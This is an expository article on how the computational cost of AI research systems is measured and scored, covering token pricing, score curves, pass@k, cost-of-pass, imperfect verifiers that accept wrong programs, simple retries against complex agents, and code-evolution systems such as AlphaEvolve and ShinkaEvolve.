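# Computational cost in the evaluation of AI research systems: budgets, repeated sampling and reproducibility

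## What AI research systems spend and how their results are scored

An AI research system combines a language model with tools and control code to carry out research tasks, such as running experiments, optimizing programs, searching for proofs or writing papers. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of a few characters each. The control code, or scaffold, determines the model's input, which tools it has and when it stops. Most systems work in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or starting a training run. The scaffold executes the action and returns the output, which the model reads before proposing the next action. One complete run on one task is a trajectory.

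Most AI research systems score higher with a larger budget because they can reason for longer, run more experiments, or attempt the whole task many times and keep the best result. A score therefore applies to a system at a given budget, which is a limit on the tokens, dollars, computing time, tool calls or hours a run may use. Evaluators disagree about where to set that limit. A tight budget can hide a system's capabilities, but with no limit a system can look useful even if nobody would pay what its results cost. Judging these concerns requires knowing what a run consumes and how evaluators calculate scores from spending and success.

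### What a run consumes

Providers price tokens by type. Input tokens are what the model reads, including instructions, files and the output of its experiments. Output tokens are what it writes. Many models also produce reasoning tokens as they work towards an answer, and providers generally bill these at the output rate. Cached tokens are input that the provider processed and stored during an earlier call, so reading them again costs much less. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, cost $5 per million input tokens, $30 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026).

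The cached rate matters because the scaffold sends the model the whole conversation so far at every round. If each of 100 rounds adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 tokens in the first round, 2,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 5.05 million, of which only 100,000 are new. With 30,000 tokens of output, the run costs about $3.88 at Sol's rates: $0.50 for fresh input, $2.48 for cached input and $0.90 for output. Without caching, it would cost about $26.

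Raw token totals are thus a poor guide to cost. For this reason, *Agentic-imodels* (2026) lists fresh tokens and cache reads in separate columns. In this study, an agent develops models and a second language model tests how interpretable they are. The paper also counts the calls to the testing model, which add a cost that depends on the model used. Each call takes roughly 1,050 tokens with GPT-4o and an estimated 2,100 with GPT-5.4, which reasons at greater length.

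Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight language models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests attached. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round reasoning problem about code, and input tokens made up most of the cost even with caching. For the same model and problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and token counts differed by up to thirtyfold. The models' predictions of their own token usage correlated with actual usage at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low. A handful of runs may therefore give a poor estimate of the average cost of an attempt.

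Tokens are only part of the expense. The experiments an agent launches also use processor time, called experiment compute here to distinguish it from the compute that runs the model. Searches and other tools may carry fees. Elapsed time matters too, and it depends on how the attempts are scheduled, since twenty attempts in parallel cost as much as twenty in sequence but finish far sooner. Agents can also require human attention. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its researchers use coding agents, reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents, holds that a spending figure should ideally include everything, experiments as well as inference.

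### What researchers at OpenAI spend

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the growth in OpenAI researchers' usage, valued at API prices, the list prices that outside customers pay. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For October, the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile $23,000, according to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This fourfold rise in the median over about two months fits Emberson's estimate of doubling roughly every month. If the median stayed at $2,400 a day, the median researcher would use about $530,000 of inference in a year of 220 working days.

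Token counts have also grown steeply. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

These figures are valuations, and OpenAI's own cost of serving the tokens may be quite different. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI attributes the growth to more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how models and scaffolds behave. List prices also change. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%. In Woolf's listing, the price per million tokens fell from $1 to $0.20 for input, from $6 to $1.20 for output, and from $0.10 to $0.02 for cached tokens. The 100-round run above would have cost about $0.78 on Luna the day before the cut and $0.16 the day after, for the same tokens. Scores in dollars therefore need to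 be reported with a date, and preferably with token counts.

The published figures show that budgets of hundreds of dollars are ordinary for people with easy access to the models, so an evaluator who stops at a few dollars per task should have a reason. The figures do not show that a cap of $5 per task is outdated, however, because they do not break spending down by problem. A researcher who uses $2,400 in a day spreads it over many tasks and often over several agents at once.

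### The score curve and ways to summarize it

A score curve gives a system's score as a function of its budget. In a 2026 note on measures of agent ability, METR writes the curve as s(x), where x can be money, tokens or time, and lists ways to reduce it to one number. Two hypothetical systems can help compare these methods. System A costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while system B costs $9 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time.

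Assume for now that attempts are independent, all tasks are equally hard, and a perfect verifier (whatever decides whether a candidate result is accepted) recognizes a correct answer when there is one. A then solves a task within n attempts with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and B with probability 1 − 0.4ⁿ.

| Budget per task | Attempts by A | A solves | Attempts by B | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2 | 19% | 0 | 0% |
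| $9 | 4 | 34% | 1 | 60% |
| $18 | 9 | 61% | 2 | 84% |
| $40 | 20 | 88% | 4 | 97% |

Most evaluations report the **score at fixed expenditure**, which is the point on a system's curve at a chosen budget. A scores higher at $5 because B needs more than that to start, but B scores higher at $9 and every larger budget. METR considers this measure sufficient when curves flatten early, and less useful when scores keep rising at high spending. Some evaluators deliberately choose a low budget because at a high one every strong model would score near the top, and the test would no longer separate them.

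The **score at the plateau** is the score beyond which further spending adds little. Under the assumptions above, both curves gradually approach 100%, so the evaluator must define "little". If the cut-off is a gain of one percentage point per dollar, A reaches its plateau after 16 attempts, with 81% for $32, and B after three, with 94% for $27. If a curve never flattens, the measure is undefined.

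**Expenditure at fixed score** is the least money needed to reach a target score. For a 50% chance of success, A needs seven attempts, or $14, and B needs $9. For a 10% chance, A needs $2 and B still needs $9. The choice of target can therefore reverse the ranking, just as the choice of budget can. A system that never reaches the target has no finite figure, which is awkward because newer models often reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached at any price.

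METR also lists the **returns to expenditure**, the slope of the curve. Doubling the budget from $18 to $36 raises A from 61% to 85% and B from 84% to 97%. A gains more from the extra money but is worse at both budgets, so a steeper curve does not by itself mean a better system.

Unlike the measures above, the **score net of cost** shows whether a result was worth the money, by assuming a value for success. METR defines it as the score that, if it were free, would be as good as using the system at its best level of spending. If a solved task is worth $100 and the buyer pays for a batch of attempts in advance, the best batch for A is 16 attempts, which nets 0.81 − 0.32 = 0.49, and the best for B is three, which nets 0.94 − 0.27 = 0.67. If a solution is worth only $18, a single attempt by A returns $1.80 on average for $2 and is not worth buying, while one by B returns an average of $10.80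 for $9. Valuing success linearly will not suit every use because, as METR points out, going from 95% to 100% reliability can matter far more than going from 40% to 45%.

The remaining metrics on METR's list compare agents with people. A *time horizon* converts an agent's score into the working time a human would need to match it. It can be calculated by marking the agent as passing or failing against a single human result on each task, or by placing its score on the whole human curve. The *expenditure horizon* is the amount of money at which agent and human make equal progress. The *expenditure saving* is the largest gap between what a person would cost and what the agent costs for the same score. The last metric divides the human's cost for a target score by the agent's. Agents A and B reach 90% reliability for $44 and $27, so if an expert charges $60 to reach it, the ratios are 1.4 and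 2.2.

The curve is harder to measure than to define because an agent may plan differently for an hour of work than for a week. METR therefore advises telling agents their budget in advance. For the same reason, measurements taken at points along one long run may not match those from separate runs, each with its own limit.

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. These results are not a score curve, because nobody had assigned the expensive runs a larger budget; the agents had simply used more, plausibly because they were stuck. The finding is good evidence that a high cost does not indicate good work, but it is little evidence of what would happen if an evaluator raised the limit.

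### Pass@k and score@k

When the extra money buys repeated attempts, the usual statistic is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. An evaluator could make k attempts and see whether any succeeded, but that yields one noisy yes or no per task. It is better to make a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized groups that contain no correct attempt. Take 20 attempts of which 2 are correct, with k = 5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five attempts from the twenty, and 8,568 of them miss both correct ones, so pass@5 = 1 − 8,568/15,504, or about 0.45. The single-attempt rate on the same data is 0.10.

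The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions. Since the attempts are independent, any five are as good a sample as any other five, and the formula averages over every possible set of five. Putting the observed rate of 0.10 directly into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 0.41, but this shortcut underestimates the true value on average. The function is concave in p, so the effects of overestimating and underestimating the rate do not cancel.

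No formula can make an estimate from a small sample precise, however. With n = 20 and k = 20, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. An evaluator would have to run well over 20 attempts on one task to measure A's true pass@20 of 88% with any precision.

Pass@k scores can also mislead when systems are compared at different budgets. A chart that puts A's pass@20 of 88% beside B's pass@1 of 60% makes A look stronger, although A's figure cost $40 and B's cost $9. At a matched budget of $40, B can make four attempts for $36 and reach a pass@4 of 97%.

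How fast pass@k grows with k depends on how the success rate varies across tasks, which the average doesn't show. Suppose a system averages 10% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. If it has a 10% chance of solving each task, twenty attempts per task will solve about 88 of them. If it always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the other ninety, twenty attempts will still solve only ten, and the money spent on retries is wasted. Both cases have the same average single-attempt score, so telling them apart requires repeated attempts on each task.

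Many research tasks have no right answer, only better and worse results, such as how much faster a program runs. For these tasks, the matching statistic is score@k, the expected best score among k attempts. It can be estimated with the same counting argument, by averaging the best score over every group of k attempts. Suppose five runs yield speedups of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6. Their mean is 1.2. Among the ten possible pairs, the best score is 1.6 in four, 1.2 in three and 1.1 in three, which averages to 1.33. Most of the gain comes from one lucky run. Score@k favours systems whose results vary widely. When the measurement is noisy, part of the apparent gain is selection noise, the inflation that comes from reporting the best of many imprecise readings.

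### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the expected cost of one attempt by its probability of success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so this ratio is the expected cost of one correct answer. The ratio is $2/0.10 = $20 for A and $9/0.60 = $15 for B. Correct answers are therefore cheaper from B, although each of its attempts costs more than four times as much.

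The figure holds only if the buyer stops at the first success. A buyer who tries A up to twenty times, stopping when it succeeds, makes 8.8 attempts on average and pays about $17.60 for an 88% chance of a solution, which is again $20 per solution. A buyer who launches all twenty attempts at once pays $40 for the same chance, or more than $45 per solution. Cost-of-pass is a long-run price and does not show what a given budget will buy. A buyer with only $5, for example, cannot use B at all, whatever the ratio.

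The average cost per attempt has to include failures too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which examined coding agents on bugs that need edits in several separate places, found that failed repairs usually used more tokens than successful ones. The excess was 32.5% in input tokens and 156% in output tokens for OpenAI's Codex, and 440% and 233% for Google's Gemini CLI. Suppose A, which fails nine times in ten, spends $1.10 on each success and $2.10 on each failure. Its average attempt still costs $2, but an evaluator who priced only the successful runs would calculate $11 per solution instead of $20.

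If a system never succeeds on a task, its cost-of-pass for that task is infinite. On the benchmark of ten easy and ninety impossible tasks, dividing the average cost by the average success rate would give $20, even though the true figure is infinite for ninety of the tasks. Erol and colleagues avoid this by computing the ratio for each problem separately and adding a human expert as a fallback, at an estimated wage. Their *frontier cost-of-pass* is the price of the cheapest option on each problem, averaged over the problems. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, it was $2.03 a problem with the expert and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and $15.33 with the expert and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with much cheaper tokens. These results show the same pattern as A and B in real data, though the models are now old.

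### Having a correct answer and finding it

Everything so far has assumed a perfect verifier. Without it, A's twenty attempts produce two correct answers on average, but there is no way to tell which they are. Choosing one of the twenty at random costs $40 and succeeds 10% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt. Pass@k measures whether at least one answer is correct, but whether a user receives a correct answer also depends on whether anyone can identify it.

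A common substitute for a verifier is majority voting, which submits the most frequent answer. B is right more often than not, so with enough attempts its correct answer wins the vote. A is right only one time in ten, so a wrong answer that it gives more often than that will tend to win instead. In the worst case, where all wrong answers are the same, voting over three attempts raises B's accuracy from 60% to 65% and the cost from $9 to $27. The cost per correct answer rises from $15 to about $42. Erol and colleagues found that, in practice, the gains from majority voting rarely justified the expense.

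As the number of samples grows, so does the gap between how often a system produces a correct answer and how often that answer can be selected. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues cited by METR, the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples. In domains without automatic checking, selection by majority voting or reward models (models trained to rate answers) stopped improving after several hundred samples. Automatic checks help only to the extent that they are accurate, and unit tests can pass an incorrect program.

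If a human expert who never makes mistakes charges $10 to check each answer, each attempt costs $12 with A and $19 with B. A correct answer then costs $120 from A and about $32 from B. The difference between the systems grows from $5 with free checking to about $88, because the expert has to check ten of A's answers for every correct one.

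## Retrying until the tests pass

DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, was an early example of how much repeated attempts can raise a score. It wrote a large number of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and picked ten of the rest. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten was correct. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaCode's accuracy was close to 0% with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Roughly doubling the score from 15% took a thousand times as many programs.

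Much of this result depended on the example tests, which cut a million candidates down to a number that someone could submit. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues found that extra samples help far less when there are no such tests and answers are chosen by majority voting or reward models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed the samples released with that study, including 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of its majority vote stayed near 43%.

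In the same data, retries help much more on some problems than on others. Ten attempts solve 61% of the problems. A single attempt succeeds 27% of the time on average, so ten would solve 96% if all the problems were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128. Switching to another model has a limited benefit, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar measured a gain of 1.6 points from mixing samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, compared with the gain of about 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

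### Simple retries against complex agents

In early 2024, the highest reported scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, came from agents with elaborate scaffolds. LDB debugs a program that fails its tests, Reflexion has the model write a critique of its failure before trying again, and LATS searches over alternative paths to a solution. All three run the example tests that come with each problem and try again when a program fails. Their scores therefore reflect both the scaffold and the extra attempts.

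Kapoor and colleagues separated the two by building simple baselines. The *retry* baseline calls the model up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests. It keeps the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, at zero. Retrying still works because the output varies somewhat even at that setting. *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature step by step from 0 to 0.5, so that later attempts differ more from earlier ones. *Escalation* starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves on to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 when the tests fail.

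They ran every agent five times and found no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the complex agents. However, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Nearly all of this money went on calls to GPT-4, so a change in its price would barely affect the ratios. Escalation was more accurate than the version of LDB that runs on GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much.

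None of the papers that introduced the complex agents had compared them with baselines like these. The gains had been attributed to planning, reflection and debugging, but retries alone could account for them. HumanEval problems are short, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that debugging or reflection may still be worth the cost on harder work, such as fixing issues in a large code base. But their result means that anyone who claims a scaffold helps has to show that it beats plain retries at the same cost.

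A price per task also leaves out the cost of designing the agent. In a second experiment, on a benchmark of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, Kapoor and colleagues first paid for a search for shorter prompts that maintained accuracy. These prompts cut the running cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks, so the search would lose money for an agent that runs on only a few hundred.

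### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

HumanEval's tests are automatic and inexpensive to run, so a model can retry a problem many times. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, presented at ICLR 2026), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that retrying can raise accuracy only up to a limit, because imperfect tests let some wrong programs through.

Suppose each attempt at a task is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. An attempt can then end in three ways:

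- a correct answer that the verifier accepts, with probability p;
- a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, with probability (1 − p)f;
- a wrong answer that the verifier rejects, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

After a rejection the system tries again, and the probabilities are the same as before. Rejections delay the end of the process without changing the odds between the first two outcomes. Whenever the process does end, the accepted answer is correct with probability

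p / (p + (1 − p)f)

and the number of retries does not appear in the formula. With f = 0.05, the result is 69% for a task with p = 0.10 and 17% for a task with p = 0.01. A verifier that wrongly accepts one bad answer in twenty sounds strict, but on the harder task the system produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, and about five of the 99 get through.

Iyengar gives the exact formula for a limited number of attempts. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that an attempt ends in acceptance, the probability of a correct result within n attempts is the ceiling above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For system A from the previous section, which costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, this gives:

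| Attempts allowed | Correct, perfect verifier | Correct, f = 0.05 | Wrong but accepted, f = 0.05 | Nothing accepted, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 17% | 46% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 50 | 99% | 69% | 31% | 0% |

The flaw in the verifier reduces the share of tasks solved slightly at five attempts and greatly at twenty. It also affects the weaker system more. System B succeeds on 60% of attempts, at $9 per attempt. With a budget of $40 per task and the same f, its share of tasks solved falls only from 97% to 95%, so its lead over A grows from 9 points to 29.

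An evaluator may not notice any of this. If the tests that stop the retries also grade the benchmark, A's score after 50 attempts is practically 100%. A also looks cheaper than it is. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *ROC-n-reroll* that the average number of attempts until an acceptance is 1/s. For A that is 6.9 attempts, or $13.80, compared with 10 attempts and $20 with a perfect verifier. The saving comes entirely from stopping early on wrong answers. A correct answer still costs $20, and for every hundred correct answers the buyer also receives 45 wrong ones that passed the tests.

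The ceiling does not apply to a proof checker, because it never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0). Rejecting correct answers is a less serious fault, since the system can usually produce another one by making more attempts.

### Why later attempts produce more wrong answers

On a single task the odds stay the same from one attempt to the next. Across a benchmark they get worse, because the tasks that are still open after several attempts are mostly the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They count a task as easy if the model solves it at least half the time. In these terms 58% of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept a quarter of all wrong programs. For 100 tasks, these values imply the following:

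| Attempt | Tasks still open | Share of open tasks that are hard | New correct answers | New wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 42% | 55.9 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 33 | 83% | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 18 | 97% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 12 | nearly 100% | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The programs accepted on the first attempt include five correct ones for each wrong one, but by the third attempt most of the newly accepted programs are wrong. If the retries go on until every task has an accepted program, about 72 of the 100 programs are correct. That improves on the 56 from the first attempt, but the test results would show a score of 100.

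### What weaker models get past the tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks. Both have extended versions with many more tests. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. They tested at least 200 programs per model and task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

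Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended tests more often, and the relationship was close to linear across model families. Even after programs that failed the original tests were filtered out, some models were less accurate than GPT-4o was in a single unfiltered attempt, so no number of retries would let them match it. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in this analysis, and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

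The wrong programs inspected by hand had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Such programs also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than correct ones did.

Iyengar finds that the false-positive rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with the strength of the model. Across 17 models on HumanEval, it ranges from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This does not contradict Stroebl and colleagues, although it seems to, because the two rates have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues plot the share of passing programs that are right. A strong model makes few mistakes, but those it makes are subtle enough to pass more often. If a model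 is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are correct. For a model that is right 10% of the time and has an f of 1.5%, the figure is 88%.

The value of f therefore depends on the model as well as the tests. The comparison of A and B above used one value for both systems, which probably favors B. An evaluator who measures a test suite's error rate with one model and then applies that rate to a stronger one will underestimate how many wrong answers pass.

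The experiments cover only small tasks, models from 2024 or earlier, and tests written by people. Stroebl and colleagues did not study agents that write their own tests, as agents often must in practice. Such tests can also reject correct programs. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it holds in any domain, but how low it is depends on the tests.

### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. But a wrong answer can be worse for users, because they may run a program with a hidden bug. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a correct program a value of 1, a task with no accepted program a value of 0, and an accepted wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They then calculated the best limit on attempts for several models, with no penalty for making more attempts.

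When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. The two-kinds model shows why. The second attempt adds 8.5 correct answers and 6.1 wrong ones per 100 tasks, so it is worth making if the penalty equals the value of a correct answer, but not if the penalty is twice that value. The third attempt is not worth making even when the two are equal. When the penalty is ten times the value of a correct answer, even the first attempt loses value on average, so the best number of attempts is zero.

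The low optimal numbers of attempts may not hold generally. In the same model, if a wrong answer costs less than about 0.6, every further attempt is worth making, so there is no optimal number. The conclusion that a handful of attempts is optimal therefore depends on a cost that the user has to supply, and Stroebl and colleagues offer no evidence of what it is in any real deployment. Results also differed between language models, which the paper does not explain. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong answers grew slowly with more attempts, so the optimal number was much higher when the cost was low.

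### Buying better verification

The ceiling assumes that the verifier's error rate stays fixed as the budget grows, but part of the budget could be used to improve the verifier. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) describes one such method, which samples many answers, has the same model check each one repeatedly, and compares the answers with one another to locate errors. With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on several benchmarks.

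Repeated checking only works if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using a pool of eight language models as judges. The test compared the decision of one randomly chosen judge with the majority decision of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The share of questions that ended with a correct answer rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 with 64.

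On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the extra calls did not help. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most judges share. The acceptance rate rose from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The ceiling depends on the ratio between these two rates, so extra checks raise it only if they increase the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

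Checks also compete with new attempts for the same budget. Iyengar counted each judge call as equal to one new answer and compared fixed policies with the best split in hindsight. Always using nine judge calls scored 1.7 points below the best split on MATH-500 and 3.8 below it on GPQA, while always using one scored 0.1 and 2.6 points below. Verification can therefore be a good use of the budget, but researchers can't know whether it is for a new task until they measure how the verifier errs on that task.

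A different reply starts from the fact that many verifiers give a score instead of a plain pass or fail. The user then chooses the threshold for acceptance, and with it the value of f. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong answers through and also rejects more of the correct ones. Let T be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The plot of T against F for every possible threshold is the verifier's ROC curve. Dorner and colleagues show that on any one question the accuracy of retrying depends only on this curve and the success rate p:

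accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

With T = 1, this is the earlier formula. Suppose A's verifier has a stricter setting that accepts half of the correct answers and 0.5% of the wrong ones. Accuracy then rises from 69% to 92%, and the average number of attempts rises from 6.9 to 18.3, which costs about $37 per accepted answer. Spending more therefore raises the maximum accuracy here, which would not be possible with a fixed suite of pass-or-fail tests.

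How much a stricter threshold can raise accuracy depends on the curve near F = 0. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, a sufficiently strict threshold gives perfect accuracy. If the highest-scoring answers are a mix of correct and wrong ones, accuracy levels off at a value determined by the slope of the curve there. Submitting the highest-scoring of n answers approaches the same limit as n grows, but stopping at the first answer above a threshold takes fewer samples on average.

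Results at low budgets are therefore a poor guide to results at high budgets, because the former depend on the lenient end of the ROC curve, the latter depend on the strict end, and one end barely constrains the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Even if the ROC curve is concave, accuracy could stop improving or rise to 100%. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small model wrote the answers and two models of different sizes scored them. Accuracy was the same with both verifiers at low budgets but clearly different at higher ones.

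This rules out extrapolating from accuracy alone, but an evaluator can measure the verifier directly, using a sample of answers whose correctness is known. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 144 pairs of models, in which one model solved problems and the other checked the solutions. An estimate from a single round of checking predicted the gain from up to ten attempts well, and better than it predicted the gain from three. Iyengar predicted results for up to 8,192 attempts from 32 labelled samples per task. With a simulated verifier, the average error was 1.9 points, against 7.6 for a power law fitted to the early results. With the real public tests of a programming contest, the errors were closer, at 2.1 and 2.8 points. Such labels are easy to get for an old benchmark, but an open research problem may have no known answers to sample from.

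### Retries by agents that use tools

In most of these experiments, each attempt was a single answer from a model. When an agent searches for information, each retry repeats the searches and makes the model read the results again. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compares ways of using extra tokens on top of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the output.

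All runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two benchmarks require searches of Wikipedia: HotPotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, and FEVER, in which the agent decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The third, GSM8K, needs only a calculator. One variant revises the answer once, without new searches. Two others run the agent three times; one takes a vote, and the other has the model combine the three runs into one answer. The last is a version of Reflexion with up to seven tries. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single ReAct run and, in brackets, the number of tokens used as a multiple of that run's total.

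| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ReAct run | 38.3% | 62.2% | 75.7% |
| One revision | +0.9 (1.35×) | +1.5 (1.71×) | +10.2 (1.28×) |
| Vote over three runs | +6.1 (3.04×) | +1.1 (3.07×) | +3.5 (3.07×) |
| Combination of three runs | +4.4 (3.86×) | +4.5 (4.29×) | +12.0 (3.75×) |
| Reflexion, up to seven tries | +7.7 (5.08×) | +16.2 (5.34×) | +9.0 (1.53×) |

The number of extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer varies enormously. A single revision on GSM8K used about 10,000, while on HotPotQA the vote used about 306,000 and Reflexion about 486,000. Simhadri attributes the difference to the kind of error. An agent can find arithmetic errors by rereading its own reasoning, whereas an agent that failed to find the right article tends to fail in the same way next time. This is plausible, but it rests on reading a selection of runs. The smaller gains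 on HotPotQA are also uncertain, since accuracy for the vote and the combination varied by about four points between repetitions.

Reflexion's figures need the most caution. After each try, the scaffold compared the answer with the answer key and stopped if it was correct. This oracle feedback amounts to a perfect verifier, which no user would have and the other methods in the table did not get. The effect is easiest to see on FEVER, which has only three possible answers, so an agent that gave a different one each time would be right by the third try. Simhadri says that both the accuracy and the token counts are optimistic. A fairer test of the critiques would compare Reflexion with ReAct runs that also retry up to seven times and stop when an answer matches the key. Kapoor and colleagues had used this kind of baseline on HumanEval two years earlier.

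The study does not give the methods equal budgets either. Each method ran until it finished, and Simhadri then used the logs to calculate results for smaller budgets, counting the questions that used the least compute first. An actual run could not follow that order, because the compute a question needs is unknown until the agent has finished with it. The order especially favors Reflexion, because the questions on which it used the most compute were almost always ones it failed after all seven tries.

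## Code evolution compared with random sampling at equal budgets

Retries suit tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. When a task has a score that can keep rising, a system can build on its best attempts instead of starting over. Code evolution works this way, and AI research systems have used it to find new algorithms and mathematical constructions. But building on earlier attempts makes each new one more expensive, so the same budget covers fewer attempts.

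### How code evolution works

The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The user writes an evaluator, a program that scores candidate solutions, and supplies a complete but possibly crude starting program, with markers around the parts that may change. The system then repeats a loop, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as follows:

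1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A language model replies with changes to the parent.
4. The system applies the changes and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It stores the program with its score, so that a good one can become a parent later.

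Often the program is only a means of finding the solution. In the circle packing problem, the aim is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The evolved program searches for positions and radii, and the evaluator checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. They say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of model samples, whereas their earlier system, FunSearch, used millions.

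ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, aims to need even fewer programs. In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) describe three main additions to the loop. First, a program's chance of being chosen as a parent rises with its score relative to the median, and is divided by 1 + N if it already has N offspring. Of two equally good programs, one without offspring is thus four times as likely to be chosen as one with three. Second, the system filters out near-copies before the evaluator runs them. When a new program is more than 95% similar to an existing one, by a numerical measure of code similarity, another model judges whether the difference matters. Third, the system shifts calls towards the language models that have recently produced the largest improvements. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's result within 150 programs.

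Lange and colleagues also tested search without evolution, and the version that ignored all earlier results did worst. However, that version asked for edits to the same starting program every time, rather than a new program from scratch. The prompt can also matter a great deal. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with random sampling at a budget of 200 programs. Runs with a "naive" prompt never improved on the starting program in either of two tasks, while all the other setups improved on it substantially.

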